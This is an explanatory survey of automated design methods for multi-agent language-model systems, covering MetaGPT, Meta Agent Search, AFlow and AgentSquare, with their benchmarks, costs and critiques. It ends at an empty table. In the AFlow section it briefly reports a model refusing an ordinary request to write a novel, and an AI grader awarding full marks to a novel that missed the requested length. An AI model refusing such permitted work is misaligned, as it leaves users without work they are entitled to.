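# Automated design of multi-agent LLM systems before deployment, and how the designs fare on unseen tasks

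## Agents, roles and topologies, and what it means to fix them in advance

A large language model takes in text and returns text. Developers often get better results by calling a model several times on one job, with different instructions for each call, and passing the output of one call to the next. An agent here is a language model called with a given prompt, and sometimes with tools such as web search, to do one part of a job. Several agents whose outputs feed into one another, or combine into one answer, make up a multi-agent system. Designing such a system means deciding how many agents it contains, what instructions each one gets and where each one's output goes.

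Engineers first made all of these choices by hand. In automated design, a search program tries many arrangements on example problems with known answers and keeps the one that scores best. The developer then deploys that arrangement unchanged on problems that were not used in the search. Researchers disagree about how well these fixed designs work on new problems, and some doubt that the search is worth the resources it uses.

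The terminology is not standardized. The field takes its name from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), which uses "agent" for the whole system rather than for one of its parts.

### One problem, three arrangements

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a word problem to show what a single model call can do. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. In the paper's illustration, a model that answers at once gives 27. When the prompt includes a similar problem with the working written out, the model writes out its own working (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and gets 9.

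Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has one model write out its reasoning before it answers. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, but a plain instruction to reason first is now common. They also checked that writing out the steps first improves the answers. When the model produced a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave its reasoning only after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning.

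The next arrangement calls the model five times with the same prompt, with some randomness in the sampling so that the reasoning differs from call to call. Suppose the answers come back as 9, 9, 29, 9 and 3. A few lines of ordinary code count them and return 9. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method, usually abbreviated CoT-SC. If the $m$ samples end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the system returns

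$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

which is simply the most frequent answer. With 40 samples, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Those scores are history, but the method is still the standard thing for a multi-agent system to beat.

Voting can be more accurate than taking a single sample. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time, and this rises towards 100% with more samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can select the right answer even when most samples are wrong. The right answer only has to be the most likely single answer, so a 30% chance of it is enough if the wrong answers scatter. If 40% of the samples make the same mistake and only 30% are right, more samples make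 the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is harder to use for code, because two correct programs rarely match character for character.

In the last arrangement, the agents have different jobs. A solver drafts an answer, a critic looks for mistakes in the draft, and a judge receives both and decides. A role is the job an agent's prompt gives it. Suppose the solver forgets about lunch and answers 29. The critic objects that the draft didn't subtract the 20 apples used for lunch, and the judge returns 9. The critic can also object mistakenly to a correct draft, and the judge can accept the objection. This system makes three calls where the vote made five, but the three calls must run one after another, while the five samples can run at once.

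Two other small arrangements are common baselines. In self-refinement, one model criticises and revises its own draft, perhaps several times. In debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a single-agent system as one sequential control loop run by one model, which may use tools and reflect on its own output. It defines a multi-agent system as several model-backed agents that interact through a structured protocol. The paper classes CoT-SC, which here takes a majority vote over five sampled answers, as single-agent. That is reasonable, since the samples share one prompt and none of them sees another, but it is a close call, because some automated methods use majority voting as an operator, a ready-made block of model calls that a search combines with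 others into larger systems.

### Topologies, workflows and fixed designs

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents pass output to which others. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from one agent to another when the first agent's output enters the second agent's prompt. For the solver, critic and judge, arrows run from the solver to both the critic and the judge, and from the critic to the judge. Common shapes include the chain, the star (everything passes through one central agent), the tree and the fully connected graph.

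A drawing like this omits the prompts, the stopping rule and what happens when generated code crashes. A workflow is the executable program that specifies these, along with the model calls, their order and any loops and conditions. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents workflows as code because basic graphs need awkward extensions to express conditions. "Design" covers everything that a person or search program chooses before the system runs: topology, roles, prompts and code.

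A fixed design can do different things on different runs. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reusable template from the graph that a particular run follows. For example, if a design has a rule that skips the judge whenever the critic finds no fault, two problems may follow different paths, but the design is still fixed because the rule was in place before the system received either problem. The design is no longer fixed if the system creates a new agent or changes the connections between agents for a specific problem. The survey also counts a method as dynamic if it prunes a large fixed graph afresh for each input, although in practice this can closely resemble a template with many branches.

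Yue and colleagues see practical advantages in fixed templates, which are easier to inspect, constrain and test under a stable budget. Their weakness is that the system cannot repair a bad structural assumption if the inputs or tools change after deployment.

### MetaGPT, an organisation that people wrote

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) is a full-sized example of a fixed design. It simulates a software company with five roles. A user states what the software should do, and the product manager turns that into a requirements document. The architect derives a list of files, the data structures and the interfaces between modules, and the project manager splits the work into tasks. The engineer writes the code, and the tester (a "QA Engineer" in the paper) writes test cases. Yang and colleagues class this design as a chain.

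The agents communicate through documents and diagrams in set formats, because Hong and colleagues worried that free conversation would distort information as it passed from one agent to the next, as in the game of telephone. Each agent puts its output into a shared message pool, subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs, and starts work only when all of them have arrived. The engineer also runs its code against unit tests and debugs it, with at most three retries.

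Using GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of those in MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. These were record scores in 2023 but mean little now. The run-and-debug loop contributed 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, so the division of labour does not explain the whole gain.

Hong and colleagues also tested the roles by removing some of them. The engineer alone produced software that rated 1.0 on a four-point scale, where 1 means that it does not work, and people had to correct it ten times. Adding the product manager, architect and project manager raised the rating to 4.0 and reduced the corrections to 2.5, but it also raised the cost from $0.92 to $1.39. No run gave the lone engineer the larger budget, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the roles and how much from the extra computation. Much of the later work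 has the same limitation.

People designed this organisation by hand rather than finding it through automated search, and they based the roles, their order and the document formats on how human software firms work. The pipeline is therefore built on assumptions about the job, mainly that it starts from a statement of requirements and ends in new code.

Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, later ran MetaGPT's pipeline with two much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on three collaborative jobs: analysing a dataset, debugging an existing code library and extending another. MetaGPT's pipeline averaged 33.9%, while four other ways of organising a team of the same size scored between 57.6% and 79.7%. The size of the gap calls for some caution, because the researchers designed the jobs themselves and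 their own method, in which the team revises its plan as it works, got the top score.

On the library extension, though, the required functions were known from the start, and a team that could not revise its initial plan was as accurate as the team that could (both about 40%). It did worse on the other two jobs, where the agents had to discover the work as they went.

MetaGPT is the kind of hand-made design that automated methods aim to replace. Madžar and Mekterović (2026), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, a survey that shares its main title with the paper by Hu and colleagues, list it with chain-of-thought, self-consistency and debate among the hand-made parts that came before the search methods. Hu and colleagues argue for automated design by pointing to the history of machine learning, where learned solutions have tended to replace hand-made ones. In computer vision, for example,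 researchers designed the features a program should look for in an image by hand, until neural networks learned better ones. This analogy is a reason to try the search, but experiments have to show whether it works.

### The design problem

The general problem fits on one line. Let $T$ be a task, $S$ the set of designs under consideration, and $G(W, T)$ the score of a design $W$ on that task. Zhang and colleagues write the goal as

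$$W^{*} = \arg\max_{W \in S} G(W, T).$$

A task here means a class of problems, in practice usually one benchmark dataset, and a query is a single problem from it. Nobody can score a design on every query it will ever meet. Methods therefore use a validation set $D$, a sample of queries with known answers, and take the average:

$$G(W, T) \approx \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{q \in D} s(W(q), q),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or something in between where the task allows partial credit. When the search ends, the developer freezes $W^{*}$ and runs it on every later query.

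Hu and colleagues break any such method into three parts:

- The search space is the set $S$. It determines which designs the method can find at all. A method that only rewrites prompts will never discover that the critic is useless and should go.
- The search algorithm decides which design to try next. Often it relies on a meta-agent, a language model that reads earlier designs with their scores and writes a new one.
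- The evaluation function is $G$. Accuracy on the validation set is the usual choice, but cost, speed or safety can enter as well.

There are too many possible designs to test them all. Five agents allow 20 possible directed connections, and so more than a million topologies ($2^{20}$), even before counting different prompts. Each candidate also has to be scored by running it on the validation queries. Methods differ mostly in how they deal with this. Some, such as AgentSquare, recombine standard modules, while others, such as ADAS and AFlow, search over programs.

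If the search space $S$ includes CoT-SC (sample five times and vote), then the best validation score in $S$ is at least as high as CoT-SC's. So if an automated design loses to CoT-SC on new queries, either CoT-SC was missing from the space, the search failed to find the best-scoring design, or the validation score did not predict performance on new queries well.

The formula above describes task-level design, in which one design serves every query in the task. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, contrast it with query-level design, where a generator $\phi$ produces a separate design $W_q = \phi(q)$ for each query $q$. In query-level design, the developer optimises the generator in advance rather than the design. Task-level search takes a lot of computation before deployment, because every candidate has to run on the validation set, but design takes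 no further computation afterwards. A query-level method has to use computation to produce a design every time a query comes in.

### New queries, new tasks, new models

"Unseen" can mean three things, and a design may work on tasks that are unseen in one sense but fail on tasks that are unseen in another. Suppose a search has produced a design with a solver, a critic and a judge for school maths problems.

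An unseen query is a new problem of the same kind as those used to design the system. Most published test scores measure only how well a design handles unseen queries. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, split each dataset at random, search for a design on 20% of it and test that design on the other 80%.

An unseen task is a different kind of problem, such as questions about a passage of text. The difference is a matter of degree, since a second set of maths problems is much closer to the first than a reading test is. An unseen model is an executor, the language model that runs inside the finished design, that the search never used. A critic that caught a weak solver's mistakes may not help a strong one. Developers replace their models often, so a design that stays in service for a year will probably have to work with an unseen model.

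There are four main views on what to do about all this:

- Search once and reuse the result: Hu and colleagues report that the designs they found kept their advantage when moved to other domains and other models.
- Make a new design for each query: Yang and colleagues call this essential, and *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) describes a controller that samples a system to suit each incoming query.
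- Transfer structure from other tasks: Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, observe that searched workflows converge on a few shapes, and conclude that a language model shown good workflows for old tasks can write one for a new task without any search.
- Use a single agent and sample it several times: Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed systems consistently did worse than CoT-SC while costing up to ten times as much.

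## Searching over programs: Meta Agent Search and AFlow

The case for searching once and reusing the result rests partly on the history of machine learning, in which learned designs have replaced hand-made ones. Besides image features, Hu and colleagues cite later cases in which search programs found better layouts for neural networks than engineers had, and language models wrote training objectives that beat most hand-made ones. They also doubt that people can keep up, because many useful building blocks for agents probably remain undiscovered, and even the known ones can interact in too many ways for engineers to work through by hand. They therefore present automated design as a way to save human effort and get good agents sooner.

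The economic argument is that the developer pays for the search only once. One run of Meta Agent Search, the algorithm that Hu and colleagues propose, cost about $300 on each of their main benchmarks. That adds 30 cents to the cost of each query if the resulting design answers 1,000 queries, and 0.03 cents if it answers a million. *MetaAgent* (2025) compared one design per type of task with AutoAgents, a method that assembles a new team for every case, and found the case-by-case designs more expensive. The comparison covered only five machine-learning tasks and six software tasks, so it is weak evidence about costs at large volumes.

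Meta Agent Search and AFlow both search over programs. A language such as Python can express any procedure a computer can carry out, so a search over code can in theory reach every possible design, including designs with loops, conditions and tools. Hu and colleagues also favor code because language models are good at writing it, people can read the resulting designs, and the search can build on existing software.

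### Meta Agent Search

Later papers often call this algorithm ADAS, after the field. Hu and colleagues give the meta-agent a small framework of under 100 lines, which handles the routine work of calling a model and formatting its prompts. The meta-agent then has to write only one function, named `forward`, which takes in a problem and returns an answer. In simplified form, a solver, a critic and a judge would look like this:

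```python
def forward(self, problem):
    draft = solver(problem, "Reason first, then answer.")
    review = critic(problem, draft, "Look for mistakes.")
    if review.no_mistakes:
        return draft.answer
    return judge(problem, draft, review, "Settle the answer.")
```

A different `forward` function could call twenty models in a loop, or none. The search runs as follows:

1. The archive, a list of designs with their scores, starts with hand-made designs such as chain-of-thought, CoT-SC, self-refinement and debate.
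2. The meta-agent reads a description of the task and the whole archive. It writes down an idea for a new design, gives it a name and codes the `forward` function. The prompt tells it to aim for a high score with "interestingly new" agents and to borrow from the research literature.
3. The meta-agent reviews its own proposal twice. In the first pass it compares the proposal with the archive, replaces it if it is not really new, and looks for errors. In the second it checks the code against a list of common mistakes.
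4. The framework runs the design on the validation set. If the code crashes, the meta-agent reads the error message and repairs the code, up to five times.
5. The design enters the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

The archive keeps weak designs as well as strong ones because Hu and colleagues expect some of them to serve as stepping stones. Their example comes from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In the third iteration, the meta-agent wrote a design that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs built on it. Ideas for richer feedback appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12, and the best design combined these ideas. It drafts five programs, collects comments on each from a simulated human reviewer and three "experts", revises each program three times and makes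 a final choice. With GPT-3.5 as the executor, it solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for CoT-SC.

Hu and colleagues credit the elaborate feedback for this gain, but their published code for the design makes that doubtful. One line, meant to remove repetition, splits all the comments into single words and keeps one copy of each in no particular order, so the agent that revises the program receives a jumble of words instead of the experts' advice. A simpler explanation is that the design gets many attempts (up to 41 model calls, where CoT-SC makes five) and keeps the programs that work on the most example grids. The 13.7% is probably also slightly inflated, because Hu and colleagues picked their top ARC designs by accuracy on the 60 test puzzles rather than the 20 validation puzzles.

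The main experiments covered four benchmarks. DROP has questions about a passage that require some counting or arithmetic, MGSM has school maths problems in several languages, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Each search ran for 30 iterations, with GPT-4 generating the designs and the cheaper GPT-3.5 executing them. Each validation set had 128 questions and each test set had 800, except for GPQA, which had 32 and 166. Hu and colleagues ran every GPQA question five times to make up for the small number.

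| Benchmark | Best hand-made design | Optimised prompt only | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 (role assignment) | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 (debate) | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 (CoT-SC) | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 (self-refinement) | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

DROP scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. All the scores come from 2024 models, so they are useful now only for comparing the columns.

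The gains of 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM are far outside the margin of error. The gains of 3.7 points on MMLU and 3.0 on GPQA could be largely chance, since each score has a margin of error of about 3.2 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the MMLU and GPQA questions, and that no arrangement of calls can supply missing facts. A better procedure has more room to help with reading and school maths, where the model mostly knows enough but makes mistakes. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a design's benefit depends on why the executor fails.

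The last column of the table comes from searches that began without any hand-made designs. These still beat every hand-made design on all four benchmarks, so the results don't depend on a good starting archive. On MGSM, the search with an empty archive scored 14 points higher than the search with the full one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the meta-agent explored more widely when it had no examples to imitate. Scores may also vary widely between runs of the same search, in which case a single run is weak evidence about the method.

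El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the experiment three times on each benchmark, with the same two models, 30 iterations and a similar starting archive. They found much smaller gains. On MGSM, Meta Agent Search scored 41.2% on the test questions, compared with 38.4% for the best hand-made design in the archive. On GPQA it scored 29.7%, compared with 30.0% for the best hand-made design. The average over the four benchmarks rose from 49.0 to 52.2.

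They also tested whether the meta-agent learns from the archive. One variant gave the meta-agent only the seven hand-made designs at every step, so it wrote each new design without access to its earlier ones. Another gave it the seven best designs so far. The table gives the test scores of the design that did best during each search.

| What the meta-agent sees | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
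|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every earlier design (the original method) | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven hand-made designs | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta-agent the full archive did worst on average. Showing it the best designs, as El and colleagues recommend, gave the highest scores during the search, but on the test questions this was no better than showing it none of its own designs. Each cell had only three runs, so the smaller differences mean little. But if earlier designs served as stepping stones to better ones, a longer history should have helped, and it didn't. The results fit about as well with a simpler explanation, that the search works like asking a capable model for 30 designs independently and keeping the best.

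More recent work drops the fixed loop. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) gives a meta-agent a time budget and access to a scorer, and lets it decide how to develop the design. The better runs used the scorer sparingly and put more work into the design between calls. The weaker runs produced a minimal design early and stopped improving it. Meta Agent Search cannot stop early, because its loop always runs 30 times, writing and scoring a new design each time.

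### AFlow

Zhang and colleagues agree that code is the right search space but argue that Meta Agent Search uses its history badly. The meta-agent has to read every earlier program in full, so the prompt fills up with irrelevant detail. AFlow narrows the search space, and its meta-agent makes one small change at a time and sees only the history of the workflow it is about to change.

To narrow the space, AFlow fixes the executor model, the randomness of its sampling and the output format, so that only the prompts and the code that connects the calls can vary. It also supplies operators, which the meta-agent can use in a single line of code:

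- Generate produces an answer or a piece of code.
- Format puts an answer into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticises a solution and then rewrites it.
- Ensemble shows several candidate solutions to a model, which picks one, whereas CoT-SC counts votes.
- Test runs generated code on test cases and asks the model to fix any failure, up to three times.
- Programmer has the model write a Python program that solves the problem, runs it and returns the output, with up to three attempts.
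- Custom is a plain model call with a prompt that the meta-agent writes.

AFlow organises the search as a tree in which every node is a whole workflow and each child differs from its parent by one modification. The root is a blank template that calls the model once with no special prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go, which explores promising branches more than others. The resemblance is loose, because a Go program estimates the value of a position from many continuations of the game, whereas AFlow scores each workflow directly and ranks all of them in one list.

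Each round begins by choosing a workflow to modify. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), which reuses the procedure, describes the candidates as the three best workflows so far plus the initial one. Keeping the initial workflow on the list lets the search start afresh if the leading branch turns out to be a dead end. Candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, has the probability

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{\exp(\alpha (s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\alpha (s_j - s_{\max}))},$$

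where $n$ is the number of candidates and $s_{\max}$ is the best score among them. The first term gives every candidate an equal share, and the second favours high scores. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$.

Suppose three workflows early in a search score 50, 60 and 62. The exponentials are $e^{-4.8} \approx 0.008$, $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.449$ and $e^{0} = 1$. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.458, gives shares of 0.6%, 30.8% and 68.6%. The formula takes 80% of each share and adds 6.7 points (a third of 20%), so the final probabilities are about 7%, 31% and 62%. The search therefore builds on the best workflow most of the time, but often builds on the second best.

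This works only if the scores are percentages. If the same workflows score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.62, the exponents are a hundred times smaller and the probabilities are 32.6%, 33.6% and 33.8%, which is almost uniform. The paper does not specify the scale and its printed search log uses fractions, so someone implementing the method from the paper could use the wrong one. A listing in the appendix also swaps the two constants ($\lambda = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.2$), which would give 16%, 36% and 47% with percentage scores.

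In the next step, expansion, the meta-agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in these experiments) reads the chosen workflow and a record of every earlier attempt to modify it, with each attempt's score. Unlike the meta-agent in Meta Agent Search, it also sees examples of problems that the workflow got wrong, with the expected answers. It then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt.

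AFlow runs each new workflow five times on the validation set and averages the scores. This takes more computation per candidate, but Zhang and colleagues expect the more accurate scores to reduce the number of rounds needed. AFlow then adds the result to the parent's record as a success or a failure, and includes that record in the meta-agent's prompt the next time the parent is selected. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three workflows have not improved for five consecutive rounds.

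Zhang and colleagues also argue that the search will reach the best possible workflow in a finite number of rounds, provided the meta-agent always has some chance of proposing an improvement. This does not guarantee any particular result after 20 rounds.

### How AFlow chooses its validation problems

AFlow reserves 20% of the problems for validation, runs the blank template on them five times, and keeps only the problems whose scores vary most from run to run.

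If a workflow solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance of its score is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when it always or never solves the problem and highest when it succeeds half the time. Dropping a problem that every candidate solves makes each round of the search cheaper without changing the ranking.

The filter uses only the blank template's results. It drops a problem that the template fails five times out of five, because the scores have zero variance, even if a workflow that writes and runs a program would solve the problem every time. The search may then miss improvements that a new structure offers. The filter also needs results to vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0 for three of their four executors, which makes repeated runs nearly identical, so few problems would show any variance.

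It isn't clear how many problems the filter removed in practice. The paper prints the log of a search on MATH, a set of competition problems from which Zhang and colleagues used 617 of the hardest. Every score in the log is a multiple of 1/595, which fits five runs over 119 problems. A fifth of 617 is about 123, so the filter seems to have removed only about four problems in that search.

For tasks with no single right answer, AFlow can replace the scorer with a language model that grades the output out of 20. Zhang and colleagues tried this on one request for a novel, apparently of exactly 20,000 words. A single call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a refusal. After eight rounds, AFlow had a workflow that writes an outline, then character profiles, then the chapters. The resulting novel was 27,000 words long, but the grading model gave it full marks. Three human graders also ranked it first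 of the eight versions, so the model correctly identified the best one, but its score did not reflect the failure to meet the requested length.

### Two searches, round by round

On GSM8K, the school maths set, the search improved on the blank template in four steps, for which Zhang and colleagues give these validation scores:

| Round | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank template | 85.9% |
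| 2 | Add an Ensemble operator | 88.7% |
| 3 | Add a check with the Programmer operator | 91.6% |
| 8 | Change the prompt so that the answer is a bare number | 93.3% |
| 10 | Change the prompt to ask for step-by-step work and double-checking | 93.5% |

The other rounds produced no improvement. In round 5 the meta-agent added a reviewer that changed the answers directly, without any reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell. In round 14 it added a step that rephrased each problem before solving it, but the new wording overemphasized discounts and accuracy fell again. Both changes were on side branches, so the search could return to the better parent and try something else.

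The final workflow generates five solutions, has the Ensemble operator pick one, and then has the Programmer operator write code to check it. If the code returns anything, the workflow outputs that; otherwise it outputs the chosen solution. A faulty program can therefore replace the chosen solution with a wrong answer even when all five solutions are correct. The workflow is still essentially repeated sampling with a selection step, a pattern that critics of automated design emphasize.

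Part of the improvement probably comes from formatting answers correctly rather than from better mathematics. A direct call to GPT-4o-mini, the executor in the main experiments, scores 92.7% on the GSM8K test questions, although the blank template started at 85.9% on the validation questions. One likely reason is that the template gave correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejected, a problem that the change in round 8 addressed. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several passages, the best workflow also ends with a step that shortens the answer to a name or short phrase. Zhang and colleagues consider this a strength of learning from feedback, and it does benefit developers, but an engineer could quickly write the same instruction by hand.

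The MATH log better shows how noisy the search is. Validation accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.4% with the Programmer operator, to 52.8% with an Ensemble operator and to 55.1% with a more detailed solution prompt. The gain from the Ensemble operator amounts to two more correct answers out of 595. The meta-agent added that operator to the same parent three times, with almost the same description, and the results were 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. It also added the detailed solution prompt twice with the same description, for 55.1% and 53.8%. Prompts and code can differ even when the descriptions are identical, so not all of this spread is chance. AFlow keeps a record of past attempts to stop the meta-agent from repeating them, but in this run it often repeated them anyway. At least three more candidates scored zero, most likely because their code crashed.

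Zhang and colleagues also ran AFlow on GSM8K with Custom as the only ready-made operator. It still reached 93.1%, with a workflow that solves each problem in three ways and compares the solutions. They say AFlow discovered this structure independently, but the standard instructions to the meta-agent already recommend generating multiple answers and voting on them.

### AFlow's results on the tasks it searched

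The main comparison covers six benchmarks, all with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. Each score is an average of three runs on the test problems.

| Benchmark | Single call | CoT-SC | ADAS | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
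| MATH | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 5.7% over the best hand-made method and 19.5% over ADAS. These figures are relative; in points, AFlow leads CoT-SC by 4.3 and ADAS by 13.1.

MBPP and MATH together account for 60% of the lead over CoT-SC, while the lead on GSM8K, where direct answers were already good, is only 0.8 points. The winning workflows for MBPP and MATH both run code. The MATH workflow uses the Programmer operator. The MBPP workflow writes three programs, picks one, tries it on a test case and repairs it if it fails. The test case is one of the problem's own, since MBPP has no separate public tests. CoT-SC has neither a code interpreter nor a test case, so the lead comes at least partly from tools rather than the search alone. A hand-written "sample, run, repair" workflow would have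 been a fairer baseline.

AFlow's workflows were not always expensive to run. On HumanEval, the workflow it found cost about 5 cents for the entire test set, compared with 18 cents for CoT-SC and 2 cents for a single call per problem.

In this table, ADAS does worse than a single model call on five of the six benchmarks, although Hu and colleagues found that it beat every hand-made design. Zhang and colleagues ran ADAS themselves, for 30 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent. Perhaps it did poorly because CoT-SC was missing from the starting archive, because Zhang and colleagues considered only new designs, or because validation scores predicted test performance poorly.

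The design that ADAS produced for HotpotQA does support their complaint that its search takes little account of the task. Three experts first answer the question. One agent then retrieves facts from a "knowledge base", another verifies them, and the three experts revise their answers. This round runs twice before a final agent sums up, making 14 calls in total. The retrieving agent is itself only a language model and has no knowledge base to consult. The design scored 64.5, while a single call scored 68.1.

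The two papers therefore disagree about how good Meta Agent Search is. El and colleagues repeated the search and got results in between, with an average gain of about three points over the best hand-made design. The AFlow paper reports no comparable repeats of its own search, and each of its scores comes from testing a finished workflow three times.

### When the search pays for itself

El and colleagues also checked the economic argument. Let $C_0$ be the one-off cost of the search. Let the searched design cost $c_d$ per query and answer a share $p_d$ correctly, and let the best hand-made design cost $c_h$ and answer a share $p_h$ correctly. They ask when the searched design becomes cheaper per correct answer, which means

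$$\frac{C_0 + n c_d}{n p_d} < \frac{c_h}{p_h}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{C_0}{p_d c_h / p_h - c_d},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries. If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of queries is enough.

Spreading the one-off cost of a search over many queries helps only if the design it finds costs less to run per correct answer than a hand-made one. Suppose a hand-made design costs 1 cent per query and gets 60% right, while a $300 search finds a design that gets 75% right. If the searched design costs 1.1 cents per query, it breaks even on cost per correct answer after 200,000 queries. At 1.3 cents it never does, because each correct answer costs more than before even without counting the search. El and colleagues found that the searched designs usually cost more per query than the hand-made ones.

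In their experiments, the search broke even on only two of the four benchmarks, DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 queries, and only when the meta-agent ignored its earlier designs. With the full archive, as in the original method, it never broke even on any benchmark. The growing archive makes each new design more expensive to write, and the resulting designs are also the most expensive to run.

Cost per correct answer is a harsh standard, though. As El and colleagues acknowledge, it suits situations where someone can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. A hospital or bank with a fixed number of queries can't make up for wrong answers by asking cheaper questions elsewhere, and it may be willing to pay more per correct answer for higher accuracy.

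Searches have also become cheaper. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports 1,740 AFlow searches on puzzles, each with 20 rounds and 20 validation problems. Running the candidates cost about $2.56 per search, or $4,454 in total, excluding the meta-agent's own calls. The validation sets were much smaller than those of Hu and colleagues, so the two prices are not directly comparable. Still, at a few dollars per search, the one-off cost hardly matters for any system with real traffic, and the main question is whether the design is worth its running cost.

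*MoFlow* (2026), which describes a search that balances several objectives at once, points out that AFlow and ADAS each search for a single trade-off between accuracy and cost. A developer who later wants a cheaper or more accurate system has to pay for a new search.

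## Searching over modules, communication graphs and roles

ADAS and AFlow search over programs. In other methods, the developer fixes most of the structure by hand and searches over the rest. As with ADAS and AFlow, the developer runs the search once and reuses the result. A smaller space takes less compute to search, but it excludes some designs from the start.

### AgentSquare: swapping the parts of one agent

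Shang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSquare*, divide an agent into four modules:

- Planning breaks the job into sub-tasks.
- Reasoning solves the sub-tasks one at a time.
- Tool use picks a tool when the model's own knowledge is not enough.
- Memory stores what the agent has seen and done, and retrieves the relevant parts later.

When the sub-tasks are finished or the reasoning gets stuck, the planning module revises the plan and the loop continues. All modules of one type have the same inputs and outputs, so the planning module of one published agent can work with the memory of another. Shang and colleagues took modules from 16 published agents, which gives 1,050 possible combinations. For a task $d$, the search looks for

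$$\arg\max_{P, R, T, M} \text{Eval}_d(P, R, T, M),$$

where the letters stand for the planning, reasoning, tool-use and memory modules.

AgentSquare searches over the internal design of a single agent. Shang and colleagues leave multi-agent systems out of their literature review and treat the interaction between agents as a separate problem. Papers on multi-agent design often list AgentSquare beside ADAS and AFlow, but its results provide little evidence about whether several agents do better than one.

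The search alternates between two steps. In the evolution step, a language model reads the task description, the existing modules and their scores, and writes code for new modules. The search puts each new module into the current agent and runs the resulting agents on the task. In the recombination step, a language model proposes replacing some of the modules in the best of these agents with others from the pool. The search stops after five rounds without improvement.

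Testing even a simple chain-of-thought agent with GPT-4o on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, costs about $60. To reduce this expense, AgentSquare's recombination step uses a language model to predict each candidate's score from the results of agents already tested. A prediction costs about 1.5 cents, or 0.025% of the cost of a full ALFWorld evaluation, and the predicted scores were close to the real ones on all six benchmarks. The search still tests new modules by running them, because there are no earlier results from which to predict their scores. A whole search with GPT-4o cost about $190 to $470, depending on the benchmark.

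The table gives the GPT-4o results on a scale from 0 to 1. The other benchmarks cover online shopping (WebShop), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), the use of several tools (M3ToolEval), travel planning (TravelPlanner) and strategy games (PDDL).

| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Random recombination | AgentSquare | AgentSquare without evolution | AgentSquare without recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
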